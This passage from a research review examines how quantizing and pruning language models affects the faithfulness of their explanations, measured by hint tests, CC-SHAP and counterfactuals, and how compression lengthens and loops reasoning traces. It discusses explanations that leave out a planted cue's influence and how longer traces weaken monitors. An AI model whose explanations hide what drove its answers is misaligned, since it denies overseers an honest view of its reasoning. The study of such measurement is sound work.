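and average the shares over all the tokens of the explanation. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the shares for the answer and the shares for the explanation. It runs from −1 to 1, and identical shares give 1. Suppose three words in a prompt have 60%, 30% and 10% of the influence on the answer. If their shares for the explanation are 50%, 40% and 10%, CC-SHAP is 0.98. If the shares are 10%, 30% and 60%, it is 0.46.

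An explanation can depend on the same input words as the answer and still misdescribe their role. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore say CC-SHAP measures self-consistency, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They say the same of hint tests.

Wang and colleagues tested counterfactuals with a self-consistency check from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024). In that paper's example, a model that has recommended against hiring someone is asked to edit the résumé so that it would recommend hiring them. The researchers then show the edited résumé to the same model in a new session, because a model that can still see the request might change its answer only to comply. If the recommendation changes, the model correctly predicted its own behaviour and the counterfactual counts as faithful. The score is the share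 of edited texts that change the model's answer.

### Small averages and large exceptions

Over the 84 comparisons, the hint score fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points and CC-SHAP by 0.05. Wang and colleagues report an average fall of 1.5% for counterfactuals, but their published scores give a smaller average fall of about 0.4 points. This fall comes entirely from film reviews, where scores dropped by 2.9 points, while scores on eSNLI and a set of news articles rose slightly.

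A single quantized model accounts for more than half of the fall in the hint score. When GPTQ reduced Qwen2.5-14B to 4 bits, its score dropped from 90.0% to 41.8% on eSNLI, from 94.3% to 49.4% on HealthFC and from 88.8% to 30.6% on ECQA. The other four quantized versions, two of them also at 4 bits, stayed within about 3 points of the original model. Without the GPTQ version, the hint score falls by an average of 1.6 points across the remaining comparisons.

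The table gives the average change from full precision for each model, over all its quantized versions and the three datasets.

| Model | Hint score (points) | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.6 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −10.2 | +0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B without 4-bit GPTQ | −0.2 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −0.5 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.7 | −0.05 |
| Llama3-8B | −5.7 | −0.05 |
| Llama3-70B | −3.0 | −0.17 |

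The Llama models were more fragile. On HealthFC, Llama3-8B fell from 84.3% to 64.0% with 4-bit bitsandbytes and to 68.0% with 4-bit GPTQ. Yet that 4-bit bitsandbytes version scored 4 points higher than the original model on eSNLI and 8 points higher on ECQA. More bits did not always give a better result. Llama3-70B lost between 9 and 11 points on every dataset at 8 bits, while none of its 4-bit versions lost more than 4.

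In 23 of the 84 comparisons, the quantized model scored higher than its parent, and the median change was a fall of 0.8 points. Many of the small changes are probably noise. The eSNLI scores differ by multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests they were measured on 500 examples. At that sample size, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points.

Individual explanations also changed more than the averages show. Wang and colleagues compared each explanation's verdict on the hint test before and after quantization. About 8.5% went from faithful to unfaithful and 4.7% went the other way, so roughly one verdict in eight changed. Some would probably have changed by chance, and without a baseline for chance changes, nobody can tell how many quantization caused.

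Wang and colleagues expected quantization to harm explanations more than task performance, but their results do not clearly support this. On average, accuracy fell by 2.4 points and the hint score by 3.5 on eSNLI and HealthFC, the two datasets for which they report accuracy. Without the 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell more than the hint score, by 2.5 points compared with 1.9.

Changes in accuracy were nevertheless a poor guide to changes in the hint score for any one model. Every quantized version of Qwen2.5-7B lost at least 11 points of accuracy on HealthFC, but none lost more than 2.3 points on the hint score. The 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-14B became 9 points more accurate on eSNLI, while its hint score fell sharply and two automatic ratings of how well its explanations were written barely changed. A developer who checked only eSNLI accuracy and those ratings would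 have judged this version an improvement.

### What the disagreement between the measures means

The hint score and CC-SHAP moved in opposite directions in 29 of the 84 comparisons. CC-SHAP did not fall in either of the two cases with the most striking drops in hint score. When Qwen2.5-14B's hint score on eSNLI dropped from 90.0% to 41.8%, its CC-SHAP rose from 0.82 to 0.90. Llama3-8B's hint score on HealthFC fell by 20 points, but its CC-SHAP stayed at 0.75.

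This is possible because the measures test different things. CC-SHAP compares how the words of an ordinary prompt, with no planted cue, influence the answer and the explanation. A quantized model could base both on the same words and still follow a suggested answer, when a prompt contains one, without mentioning it.

The disagreement also appears in full-precision models. On ECQA, Qwen2.5-7B has a higher hint score than Llama3-8B (87.2% versus 61.6%) but a lower CC-SHAP score (0.04 versus 0.95). Parcalabescu and Frank found the same kind of conflict when they ran eight earlier tests and CC-SHAP on 11 models. On eSNLI, one Llama 2 model's scores on the earlier tests ranged from 1% to 65%.

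These results don't measure a single quantity called faithfulness, so they don't show it falling by 3% or 4%. The hint score is the more relevant of the two for someone who relies on explanations to reveal outside influence. By its definition, a fall from 90.0% to 41.8% means that the share of answers that changed without any mention of the cue rose from 10% to 58%. Explanations omit the cue's influence far more often whether the cue changed more answers or the model acknowledged it less, but the cause matters for repairing the model, and separate figures for s and a would show which it was.

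The counterfactual check has a different weakness, because a model can pass it by rewriting the whole text. On news articles, 4-bit GPTQ raised Llama3-8B's score from 48.8% to 65.2%, the largest improvement on that measure. But the model edited more tokens, on average, than the original article contained. A different answer after that much rewriting shows very little about which part of the original mattered.

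### People noticed a difference that model judges missed

Wang and colleagues also asked 48 native English speakers to rate explanations for trustworthiness and coherence on a five-point scale. The explanations came from three of the Qwen models on eSNLI, each at full precision and in three quantized versions. For step-by-step explanations, the average trust rating fell from 3.42 at full precision to 3.05 after quantization, and coherence fell from 3.38 to 3.07. Ratings for counterfactuals fell more, from 3.90 to 3.16 for trust and from 3.64 to 2.96 for coherence.

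Each person rated 15 explanations, so the average for any one version and type of explanation comes from only about 30 ratings. Even so, people trusted the quantized version less than its parent in eight of nine comparisons for step-by-step explanations and in all nine for counterfactuals.

These ratings show that quantization made the explanations less convincing. They don't measure faithfulness, because a reader cannot see what drove the model's answer. Still, explanations that become less convincing are safer than ones that become less faithful and stay just as persuasive.

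Three language models rated the same examples, and their ratings did not significantly correlate with the human ones. For step-by-step explanations, this is weak evidence that the models are poor judges. With only 12 model versions to compare, a correlation had to reach about 0.58 to be significant, and the highest was 0.51. The judges also gave most of these explanations high marks, which left little room for scores to show a decline. The mismatch was clearer for counterfactuals. People gave their highest trust rating, 4.30, to full-precision Qwen2.5-72B, while the judge DeepSeek-R1 gave it 2.20, the second-lowest of its 12 ratings.

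The unreliability of model judges also weakens a more dramatic claim in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu, 2026), which used a language model to sort 30,000 step-by-step answers by type of failure. At 4 bits, accuracy never fell by more than 3.1 points. But in a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the share of wrong answers that the judge attributed to skipped steps rose from 44% to 78%. Among the same model's correct answers, incomplete reasoning became less common, so the results are mixed.

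A second judge labelled 600 of the answers and agreed with the first on 71% of them, but the two never agreed on the answers in one of the categories. The paper's example of a wrong answer with skipped steps says that a car travelling at 60 miles per hour for two and a half hours covers 150 miles, which is correct. In a second Llama model, most of the change had already appeared at 16 bits, the usual precision of an unquantized model. The study gives some reason to check whether small quantized models skip steps, but it does not establish that they do.

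### A larger quantized model or a smaller one at full precision?

Developers often quantize a large model because they would otherwise have to use a small one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the larger quantized model usually gives more faithful explanations, and the hint scores strongly support this. In the Llama family, the quantized 70B models beat the full-precision 8B model in 11 of 12 comparisons. All the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B beat full-precision Qwen2.5-7B on all three datasets.

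The fairest comparison is between models that need about the same amount of memory. Qwen2.5-32B's 32 billion weights take up about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, while Qwen2.5-7B's 7 billion take up 14 at 16 bits. The three 4-bit versions of the 32B model scored higher than the full-precision 7B model every time, by between 0.6 and 4.6 points. On CC-SHAP, the 4-bit versions almost matched the 7B model on eSNLI and scored higher on the other two datasets.

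CC-SHAP gives the opposite result for the Llama models. Every quantized version of Llama3-70B scored lower than full-precision Llama3-8B on every dataset. Quantization explains only part of this gap, because the 70B model already scored lower at full precision, though only barely on eSNLI.

The evidence conflicts on whether larger models produce more successful counterfactuals. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the same two families and found that size was the strongest predictor of whether a model's edits changed its own answer. Wang and colleagues' results show the same pattern for the Qwen models on film reviews but not on news articles, where full-precision Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 35.4% of the time and the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-72B between 24.6% and 31.2%.

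Wang and colleagues also conclude that larger models keep more of their faithfulness when quantized, but the evidence for this is weaker. Llama3-70B lost less than Llama3-8B on the hint score but three times as much on CC-SHAP. Among the Qwen models, apart from the one collapse, size made almost no difference to how much the hint score fell. CC-SHAP fell noticeably only in the two largest Qwen models, with the drop almost entirely on ECQA.

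### How far this reaches reasoning models

These six models were not trained to reason at length, and the tasks could be answered in a few sentences, so small errors had less chance to build up than in a long trace. Wang and colleagues also did not test quantization below 4 bits. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy falls much faster at 3 bits, and *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that aggressive quantization lengthens traces.

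No published hint test appears to compare a reasoning model with a quantized version of itself. Researchers may have tested some quantized models without knowing it. Young ran 12 reasoning models through an online service that passes requests to different providers, and warns that some of those providers may have quantized the models. An acknowledgement rate published for a model may therefore be based partly on responses from a quantized version.

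Two other experiments come closer, though neither is a hint test. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, measured how much Qwen3-4B's answers causally depend on its chain of thought, before and after 4-bit quantization. Xin switched off the model's extended reasoning mode. The model had to track four letters in four boxes through up to 24 swaps, writing down the contents of every box after each swap. Xin then replaced one written state with a different arrangement and let the model continue. If the model relies on what it has written, its answer should follow from the altered state.

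The full-precision model's answer matched the altered sequence 91.3% of the time and the quantized model's 86.9%. The quantized model seems to have depended on its trace as much as before but made more mistakes in following it, so the drop may not contradict the expectation that a weaker model will need its trace more. On problems with four or more swaps, both models could only guess when they had to answer without writing the steps. The quantized model was also no more likely to return to the correct sequence (1%, compared with 2% for the full-precision model), and it more often gave an answer that matched neither sequence (11%, up from 7%). Its accuracy when tracking unaltered states fell too, from 96% to 88%.

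Ai, He and Guo (2026), in *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, kept the long reasoning mode on and went down to 2 bits, but they quantized the KV cache, not the weights. They first had full-precision Qwen3-8B write a complete trace, then gave that trace to the same model with a quantized cache, which wrote only the final response. Any difference must therefore come from how well the model could use an existing trace, so the experiment cannot show whether quantization changes the traces a model writes.

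To test this, Ai and colleagues inserted a false statement of the answer into the trace and checked whether the model changed its final answer. On competition mathematics, the model kept its answer 92.8% of the time with the ordinary cache and 90.7% with the quantized one. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, the rates were 95.9% and 92.9%. The largest drop, from 71.3% to 63.9%, came on questions whose answers were scattered across very long documents. Accuracy on those questions also fell by about 15 points.

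A judge model also checked whether the reasoning behind each correct answer was sound, and it agreed with a human on 95% of such judgments. In mathematics, quantizing the cache made almost no difference. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy barely changed (57.7% before, 58.8% after), but the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning rose from 42.3% to 55.5%. Ai and colleagues understate this increase when they describe the quantized cache as close to the original on all their measures. Still, quantization keeps the whole trace available at lower precision, and it did much less damage than methods that delete parts of the cache, one of which raised the share of flawed reasoning in mathematics from 4.3% to 65.5%.

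## What do quantization and pruning do to the length and shape of the trace?

Aggressive quantization and pruning make reasoning models write longer and more repetitive traces. In some traces the model reaches the right answer and then abandons it, and other traces never finish. Mild compression usually changes much less. These findings come from studies of models that reason at length, whereas the hint tests that found a small average loss of faithfulness used quantized chat models. But the studies of reasoning models measured only accuracy and length, so they provide indirect evidence about faithfulness.

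### Right answers that the model abandons

Lotfi and colleagues at Meta studied this most closely, in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*. They quantized five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Four were R1-Distill models, and the fifth was QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. They used GPTQ and AWQ to reduce the weights to 4 or 3 bits, and FlatQuant to reduce the weights, activations and KV cache together to 8 or 4 bits. They tested the models on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH-500 (competition-style problems), 120 AIME problems, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench (programming).

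Quantization degraded the smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the most. On MATH-500, 3-bit AWQ cut its accuracy from 85.6% to 47.0% and lengthened its average trace from about 5,200 tokens to 23,400. With 3-bit GPTQ, accuracy fell to 71.6% and the average trace grew to 6,800 tokens. The table gives accuracy and average trace length in tokens across all five benchmarks.

| Model | 16 bits | 4-bit AWQ | 3-bit AWQ | 3-bit GPTQ |
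|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.5%, 11,248 | 46.3%, 13,062 | 29.0%, 28,048 | 37.8%, 15,026 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.5%, 8,988 | 62.2%, 9,344 | 57.3%, 11,015 | 56.0%, 10,976 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.3%, 9,551 | 58.1%, 9,958 | 46.8%, 10,068 | 49.7%, 12,735 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 70.7%, 8,502 | 70.4%, 8,358 | 66.7%, 9,733 | 65.5%, 8,274 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.0%, 9,947 | 78.1%, 10,407 | 72.9%, 10,546 | 72.6%, 10,258 |

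For the four models above 1.5 billion weights, 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ each changed average accuracy by at most about 3 points and trace length by at most 7%. Versions that lost more accuracy also tended to write longer traces, with exceptions. Three-bit AWQ lowered the Llama model's accuracy by 14.5 points but lengthened its traces by only 5%, and 3-bit GPTQ lowered the 14B model's accuracy by about 5 points while slightly shortening its traces.

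To find out whether the extra text was causing mistakes, Lotfi and colleagues sorted the 1.5B model's wrong answers on MATH-500 into four types. They labelled some by hand and had GPT-5 label the rest, after checking that its labels matched theirs more than 95% of the time. They call an error overthinking if the trace reaches the correct solution but the model does not commit to it. The other types are a wrong approach from the start, a calculation error, and an "other" category that includes badly formatted answers.

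At full precision, the model made 72 errors, of which 19 (26%) were overthinking. With 3-bit AWQ, it made 265, of which 139 (52%) were overthinking. In one problem, the task was to write the largest eight-digit base-2 number in base 10. The full-precision model answered 255 in 1,124 tokens. The quantized model also worked out 255, but then considered whether "eight-digit" had another meaning, or whether the question was about a base-10 number made of 0s and 1s. It had still not given a final answer after 5,494 tokens.

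The 52% is the highest of three figures. Overthinking made up 38% of errors with 4-bit FlatQuant and 27% with 3-bit GPTQ, and the GPTQ share is almost the same as at full precision. Overthinking accounted for 120 of the 193 errors that AWQ added and 20 of the 70 that GPTQ added. Quantized models therefore abandon right answers more often, but most of the new errors in the GPTQ version were of other kinds. The researchers' blog post on the work presents overthinking as one of possibly several effects of quantization.

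### Why words of doubt shift most

Lotfi and colleagues then looked for the points in a trace where quantization makes a difference. They gave the full-precision model and the 3-bit AWQ version the same text so far and compared the probabilities that each assigned to the next token, using the KL divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the full-precision model's probability for token v, q(v) is the quantized model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. The researchers assigned each value to the token the quantized model wrote at that point, then averaged the values for each token that appeared at least 50 times.

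The tokens with the highest averages were mostly words that open a new line of thought, such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively". Those with the lowest were mathematical symbols and formatting. This is probably because one next token is usually much more likely than the others in the middle of a calculation, while at the start of a sentence "So" and "Wait" can be almost equally likely.

When a language model scores candidate tokens, a difference of 1 between two scores makes one token about 2.7 times as likely as the other. Suppose a rounding error raises the score of "Wait" by 1 when the only other candidate is "So". If the two tokens were similarly likely, the probability of "Wait" might rise from 38% to 62%, a divergence of 0.12. If the same error instead raises the score of a wrong digit where the right one was almost certain, the wrong digit's probability might rise from 0.25% to 0.67%.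 The divergence is then about 0.002, and the calculation almost always continues correctly.

The measurements fit this account. The divergence at a position rose with the full-precision model's uncertainty there (rank correlation 0.92). Hesitation words were two to four times as likely to be among the top 20 candidates at uncertain positions as elsewhere.

However, a high divergence means only that the two models disagree, and a rounding error could just as easily make "Wait" less likely. Lotfi and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that the change favours hesitation. In full-precision traces, the high-divergence tokens appeared about half as often as the low-divergence ones (a ratio of 0.57), while in the 3-bit traces they appeared slightly more often (1.15). Overthinking could explain part of this increase, since a model that overthinks will write "Wait" a lot, whatever caused the overthinking.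 Lotfi and colleagues describe their explanation as an intuition for one kind of failure, not a full causal account.

### Penalizing the words of doubt

A direct test of the explanation is to make those words less likely. Lotfi and colleagues chose 50 tokens that express hesitation and subtracted a fixed penalty λ from their scores at every step:

z′(v) = z(v) − λ

where z(v) is the token's original score. In the example above, a penalty of 1 would bring "Wait" back from 62% to 38%.

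Across the 1.5B model's six quantized versions and all five benchmarks, the penalty shortened traces by an average of 12% to 23%, depending on its strength, while average accuracy held steady or rose slightly. Penalizing 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Penalizing the 50 tokens with the lowest divergence made traces up to 41% longer and lowered accuracy by up to 9.5 points. Raising the scores of the hesitation words, instead of penalizing them, lengthened traces by up to 445%. The hesitation words therefore help control how long the model reasons.

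With the best penalty, the 3-bit AWQ version made 58 overthinking errors on MATH-500, down from 139, and its accuracy rose from 47.0% to 61.2%, still 24 points below full precision. The gain is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried eight penalty strengths and reported the one that gave the best accuracy on the same benchmarks. The penalty shortened full-precision traces too, by 6% to 10%, so quantization seems to amplify a tendency the models already had.

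The penalty could make traces less informative to readers, which these benchmarks do not measure. A sentence such as "But the professor thinks it is B" starts with a penalized word, so making such words rarer might remove admissions of outside influence along with the pointless doubts. The same concern arises when developers train models for brevity.

### Longer traces at the same accuracy

Lian, Krichene and colleagues measured the change in length more broadly. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, define a token inflation ratio:

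inflation = (average length after quantization − average length before) ÷ average length before

If the average length grows from 8,000 to 10,000 tokens, for example, the increase is 25%. This percentage was computed for each of six reasoning benchmarks and then averaged. The tests used two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 30 billion weights. The models always chose the most likely next token, which removes the randomness of sampling.

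At 4 bits, the standard methods lengthened traces by 4% to 14%. Rounding each weight to the nearest available value, without trying to limit the resulting error, lengthened them by about 43% in both models. At 3 bits, the increase ranged from 19% to 292%. The highest averages came from the 4B model and are largely due to one benchmark, a set of basic Python exercises on which 3-bit AWQ made traces more than ten times as long. On AIME, the same quantized model's traces grew by 45%.

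A developer who measured only accuracy would have missed some of these changes. After plain rounding to 4 bits, the 30B model's traces were 43% longer, but its average accuracy on the six benchmarks was 75.6%, compared with 74.8% before. Three-bit GPTQ lengthened traces by 19% and left accuracy at 74.7%. The tests used at most 100 questions per benchmark, so small differences in accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

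These results also show that the choice of calibration text can't be the whole reason for the gap between AWQ and GPTQ in the earlier experiments. Lotfi and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on reasoning traces but AWQ on general text, which might have put AWQ at a disadvantage. But Lian and colleagues used reasoning traces as their standard calibration data, and 3-bit AWQ still lengthened the 4B model's traces by 276%, compared with 49% for GPTQ.

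Some of the added text seems to be repetition. Lian and colleagues split each trace into k steps and used a second model to rate how similar in meaning each pair of steps is. Their repetition score is the share of steps that closely resemble at least one other:

repetition = (number of steps i for which some other step j has similarity s(i, j) ≥ τ) ÷ k

where τ is the threshold for a close resemblance. If four steps out of ten have a near-duplicate, the score is 0.4. On the Python exercises, many traces scored higher after 3-bit GPTQ than before. But a longer trace gives each step more chances to find a match, so the score would tend to rise with length even if the model's style had not changed.

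The 30B model's traces grew more, and more consistently, on questions it had answered correctly at full precision than on questions it had got wrong, where some quantized versions wrote shorter traces than the original. Rambling failed attempts therefore do not seem to be the main source of the increase. Selection could explain part of this pattern, since the full-precision model may have happened to write shorter traces in the runs where it succeeded.

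Longer traces use up some of the time that quantization saves. The 4-bit version of the 4B model produced each token 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as the original, but took 292 seconds to complete a set of reasoning problems that the original completed in 285. Quantization also lengthened traces when the models used software tools over several turns. Three-bit GPTQ made the 30B model write 24% more reasoning while its average number of tool calls stayed at about 7.4, so a monitor would have to read more text for each action.

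### Pruned models that never finish

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, found that heavily pruned models often keep reasoning until they hit the length limit. They pruned six reasoning models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, mostly using SparseGPT with OBC-Prune's method of weighting the calibration data. Each model could write up to 16,384 tokens per problem, and an answer counted as correct only if the model stopped reasoning and committed to it.

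The table shows what happened at 60% sparsity to the answers that each model had got right before pruning. It covers the 2025 AIME and the harder half of MATH-500.

| Model | Benchmark | Still correct | Never finished | Finished but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 6% | 83% | 11% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500 | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2025 | 44% | 28% | 28% |
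| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 78% | 17% | 5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AIME 2025 | 46% | 37% | 16% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | MATH-500 | 74% | 16% | 9% |

The 83% is an average of 22.5 out of only 27 answers. The larger models lost far fewer answers this way. At 50% sparsity, the 7B model left only 4% of its formerly correct MATH-500 answers unfinished.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that much of the damage from pruning comes from models failing to stop, rather than from faulty reasoning. The MATH-500 results support this, since raising sparsity from 50% to 60% increased the 7B model's share of unfinished answers by 13 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by only 1. The evidence is weaker on AIME, where the 7B model lost as many answers to mistakes as to unfinished reasoning. Models also probably finish easier problems more often, which would make their reasoning look better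 preserved than it is.

Raising the token limit made almost no difference. The researchers let unfinished AIME attempts continue to 65,536 tokens, four times the original limit. Of the 7B model's 68 unfinished attempts at 60% sparsity, 10 then finished, and none was correct.

As with quantization, some of these traces already contained the right answer. A search for phrases such as "so the answer is" found the right answer in 41% of the 7B model's unfinished MATH-500 traces at 60% sparsity and 39% of the 14B model's. The answer typically first appeared after about 2,000 tokens, and the reasoning then continued for about 14,000 more. When a language model checked 250 traces, its results matched the search results 96% of the time.

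At 60% sparsity, the 14B model left about 20% of the MATH-500 problems unfinished. If 39% of those traces contained the right answer, stopping in time would have added roughly 8 points of accuracy. Pruning lowered accuracy by 21 points (from 88.4% to 67.6%), so by this rough estimate, more than half of the loss must have other causes.

The pruned models could often still identify where to stop. The researchers fed them correct traces written by the unpruned model and measured the probability they gave to the end-of-reasoning marker at the point where the unpruned model had written it. On AIME, the 7B model gave the marker a probability of 96% at 60% sparsity but only 4% at 70%. At moderate sparsity, a model would therefore stop at the end of a good trace, but the traces it writes itself often never reach that point.

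One reason is that they loop. Nguyen and colleagues call a paragraph cyclic if at least half of the distinct eight-word sequences in it and an earlier paragraph, taken together, appear in both. They had the 7B model continue correct AIME traces that already contained the answer. In the unpruned model, the next paragraph was cyclic 2.6% of the time after a non-cyclic paragraph and 2.9% of the time after a cyclic one. At 60% sparsity, these rates were 6.4% and 32.7%. They imply that only about 9% of the pruned model's paragraphs were near-copies, so most of its continued reasoning was either new or reworded.

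The researchers also tried to correct the problem without retraining. They measured how the model's internal activity differed between continuations that finished and those that did not, then added that difference to its activity while it was writing. At 60% sparsity, this raised the share of MATH-500 problems that the 14B model finished from 80.2% to 88.9%, and its accuracy from 67.6% to 72.5%. The accuracy gain recovers more than half of the estimated 8 points.

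### Calibrating on the model's own traces

A better choice of calibration data can prevent some of this damage. As described earlier, a pruner tries to preserve each layer's output on a sample of text. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Accurately Pruned via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, point out that most of what a reasoning model processes is text that it has just written itself. Their method has the unpruned model solve the calibration problems, writing up to 8,192 tokens for each, and records the inputs that reach every layer along the way. The pruner then minimizes the same error as before,

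‖WX − ŴX‖², with X = [X_prompt, X_trace]

so that the layer's inputs from the trace count as well as those from the problem.

The benefit of calibrating on the model's traces grows with sparsity. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 93.6% on MATH-500 before pruning. At 50% sparsity, it scored 74.4% when the calibration data was web text, 81.2% when it was only mathematics problems, and 90.0% when it included the model's traces. Lucas and colleagues report running time instead of trace length. The full test took 23 minutes for the unpruned model, 135 minutes after calibration on web text, and 35 minutes after calibration on traces. Setting scattered weights to zero doesn't normally slow the production of each token, so the extra time presumably comes mostly from extra text.

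A pruned model may write longer traces even when it keeps its accuracy. At 40% sparsity with trace calibration, the 14B model scored 94.2%, compared with 94.1% before pruning, but the test took 66 minutes instead of 50. A few very long traces may account for much of this kind of increase. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, the 7B model at 40% sparsity took 25% longer than the unpruned model, but with a limit of 8,192 tokens the two took the same time and their accuracy differed by less than a percentage point.

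Pruning preserves more accuracy when the calibration data includes the model's own reasoning. In *Think Before You Prune*, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 50.9% after calibration on web text and 60.1% after calibration on the model's own responses. Calibration on only the final solutions from those responses gave 55.7%, about the same as calibration on solutions written by people. Pruned models produced traces about as long as those of the unpruned models on simple tasks and longer ones on hard tasks, but calibration on selected traces of the model's own made this increase much smaller.

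The choice of calibration data also affects a quantized model's accuracy and trace length. When Lian and colleagues reduced the 4B Qwen3 model to 3 bits with GPTQ, calibrating on Wikipedia text gave 28% accuracy and traces of about 30,000 tokens. Calibrating on the model's own mathematical reasoning gave 65% and 12,000 tokens. Training the model to work with rounded weights gave 68% and 9,500 tokens, close to the full-precision model's 73% and 8,500.

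But better accuracy does not guarantee that a pruned model will finish its attempts. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the 7B model at 50% sparsity, using Lucas and colleagues' trace calibration method. It solved 24% of AIME problems but finished only 33% of its attempts. A version pruned on web text solved 19% and finished 48%. These differences may not be due only to the calibration data, because the first version used SparseGPT and the second used Wanda.

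Lucas and colleagues also found that, compared with calibrating on the problems alone, adding traces preserved the model's internal activity better while it was reasoning but slightly worse while it was reading the prompt. The hint in a hint test is part of the prompt, but it is unknown whether so small a change would affect how a model uses or reports it.

### What abandoned answers and loops mean for a reader

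When a trace contains the right answer but the model gives a different one, the trace can mislead a reader who stops early. Someone who stopped reading at 255 would wrongly expect the model to answer 255. But nothing is concealed, because the doubts about 255 are written out later in the trace.

Whether such a trace is unfaithful depends on how it ends. Suppose the model works out 255, then reasons its way to 511 and answers 511. The trace accurately shows how the model reached a wrong answer. If the trace instead settles on 255 and the model answers 511, something outside the trace must have changed the answer. If the model never finishes, there is no answer to explain. Lotfi and colleagues count both reversals and endless doubt as overthinking and do not report how often a trace settled on one answer and the model gave another, so their 52% is not a rate of unfaithfulness.

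If a rounding error tips the model into writing "Wait", the model then has to continue the sentence, and it may give a reason for doubt that did not cause the "Wait". The doubt about the meaning of "eight-digit" might have arisen this way. The trace would still show what the model did next, but not why it began to hesitate. To test this, a study would have to follow individual doubts back to their causes, and none of these studies tried to.

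The effect on legibility is more certain. Loops and repeated checks make it harder for a person to find the steps that mattered, and a longer trace gives an automated monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. A monitor that reads only part of each trace would miss more of a longer one. At roughly four characters per token, the 4,000 characters that Young's panel of judges saw would cover about a fifth of the 1.5B model's average MATH-500 trace at full precision, but about 4% of its average trace with 3-bit AWQ.

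None of these studies of quantization and pruning tested whether a trace acknowledges an outside influence, but their results show what could go wrong in a hint test on a heavily compressed reasoning model. A model that keeps reopening settled questions will probably switch answers by chance more often, which distorts the acknowledgement rate. Unfinished traces also produce no answer to count. At 60% sparsity, the 7B model left 57% of its AIME attempts unfinished, compared with 20% before pruning. A hint test would therefore mostly cover the problems it found easier, unless researchers compared the pruned and original models only on questions that both finish.

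## Do distilled models depend on their traces more than other reasoning models?

Distilled models follow the text of their traces more readily than similar models trained by reinforcement learning, but whether they need their traces more is less clear. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that distilled models changed their initial answer after reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. That gap probably overstates the difference in reliance, because some of the distilled models could only guess when they had to answer without a trace. The difference is clearer when researchers plant a false conclusion at the end of a trace. These experiments test distilled models directly, but they measure how much the answer depends on the trace, and a model can depend heavily on a trace that leaves out other influences on its answer.

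### Answers before and after the trace

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three R1-Distill models (Qwen-7B, Qwen-32B and Llama-8B) with two models trained by reinforcement learning, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B. They also tested three instruction-tuned models, which are ordinary chat models that write out steps when prompted to. Most of the multiple-choice questions came from tasks where earlier research had found little benefit from written steps, such as common-sense questions (CSQA), short puzzle stories (MuSR) and the American law school admission test (LSAT).

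Each model first wrote a full trace and gave its final answer, A. The researchers split the trace into steps at the blank lines. They then gave the model the prompt P with only the first i steps, told it to answer at once, and recorded its confidence in A:

c_i = p(A | P, r₁, …, r_i)

Here r₁ to r_i are the steps so far, and the probabilities of all the options add up to 1. The first value, c₀, is the model's confidence before it has any of the trace. If the values run 0.22, 0.25, 0.31 and 0.90, the model settled on its answer only at the last step. If they run 0.88, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.93, the trace made little difference.

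Instruction-tuned models changed their initial answer in 25% of cases, about as often as the models trained by reinforcement learning. Their confidence mostly stayed flat, as did Qwen3-32B's, except on the harder science questions of GPQA. In the distilled models, confidence in the final answer clearly rose during the trace, often jumping at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take the late jump as a sign that the model needed the whole trace. They suggest that distilled models learned reasoning procedures from R1's traces, and that no later training pushed those traces towards what people like to read.

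### The trouble with the initial answer

The 65% is meaningful only if the initial answer shows how well the model can do without a trace. On CSQA, which has five options per question, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 19% without a trace, about chance. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, built on the same base model, scored 87%, so the distilled model very likely had the knowledge to answer many of these questions too. Its scores without a trace were not near chance on other tasks. The table gives the accuracy of the three 32B reasoning models without and with a trace.

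| Task | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 19% → 86% | 84% → 87% | 85% → 84% |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 47% → 78% | 73% → 81% | 71% → 78% |
| MuSR, team allocation | 22% → 89% | 61% → 75% | 55% → 72% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 61% → 69% | 65% → 71% | 61% → 66% |
| MuSR, object placement | 53% → 54% | 46% → 50% | 47% → 54% |
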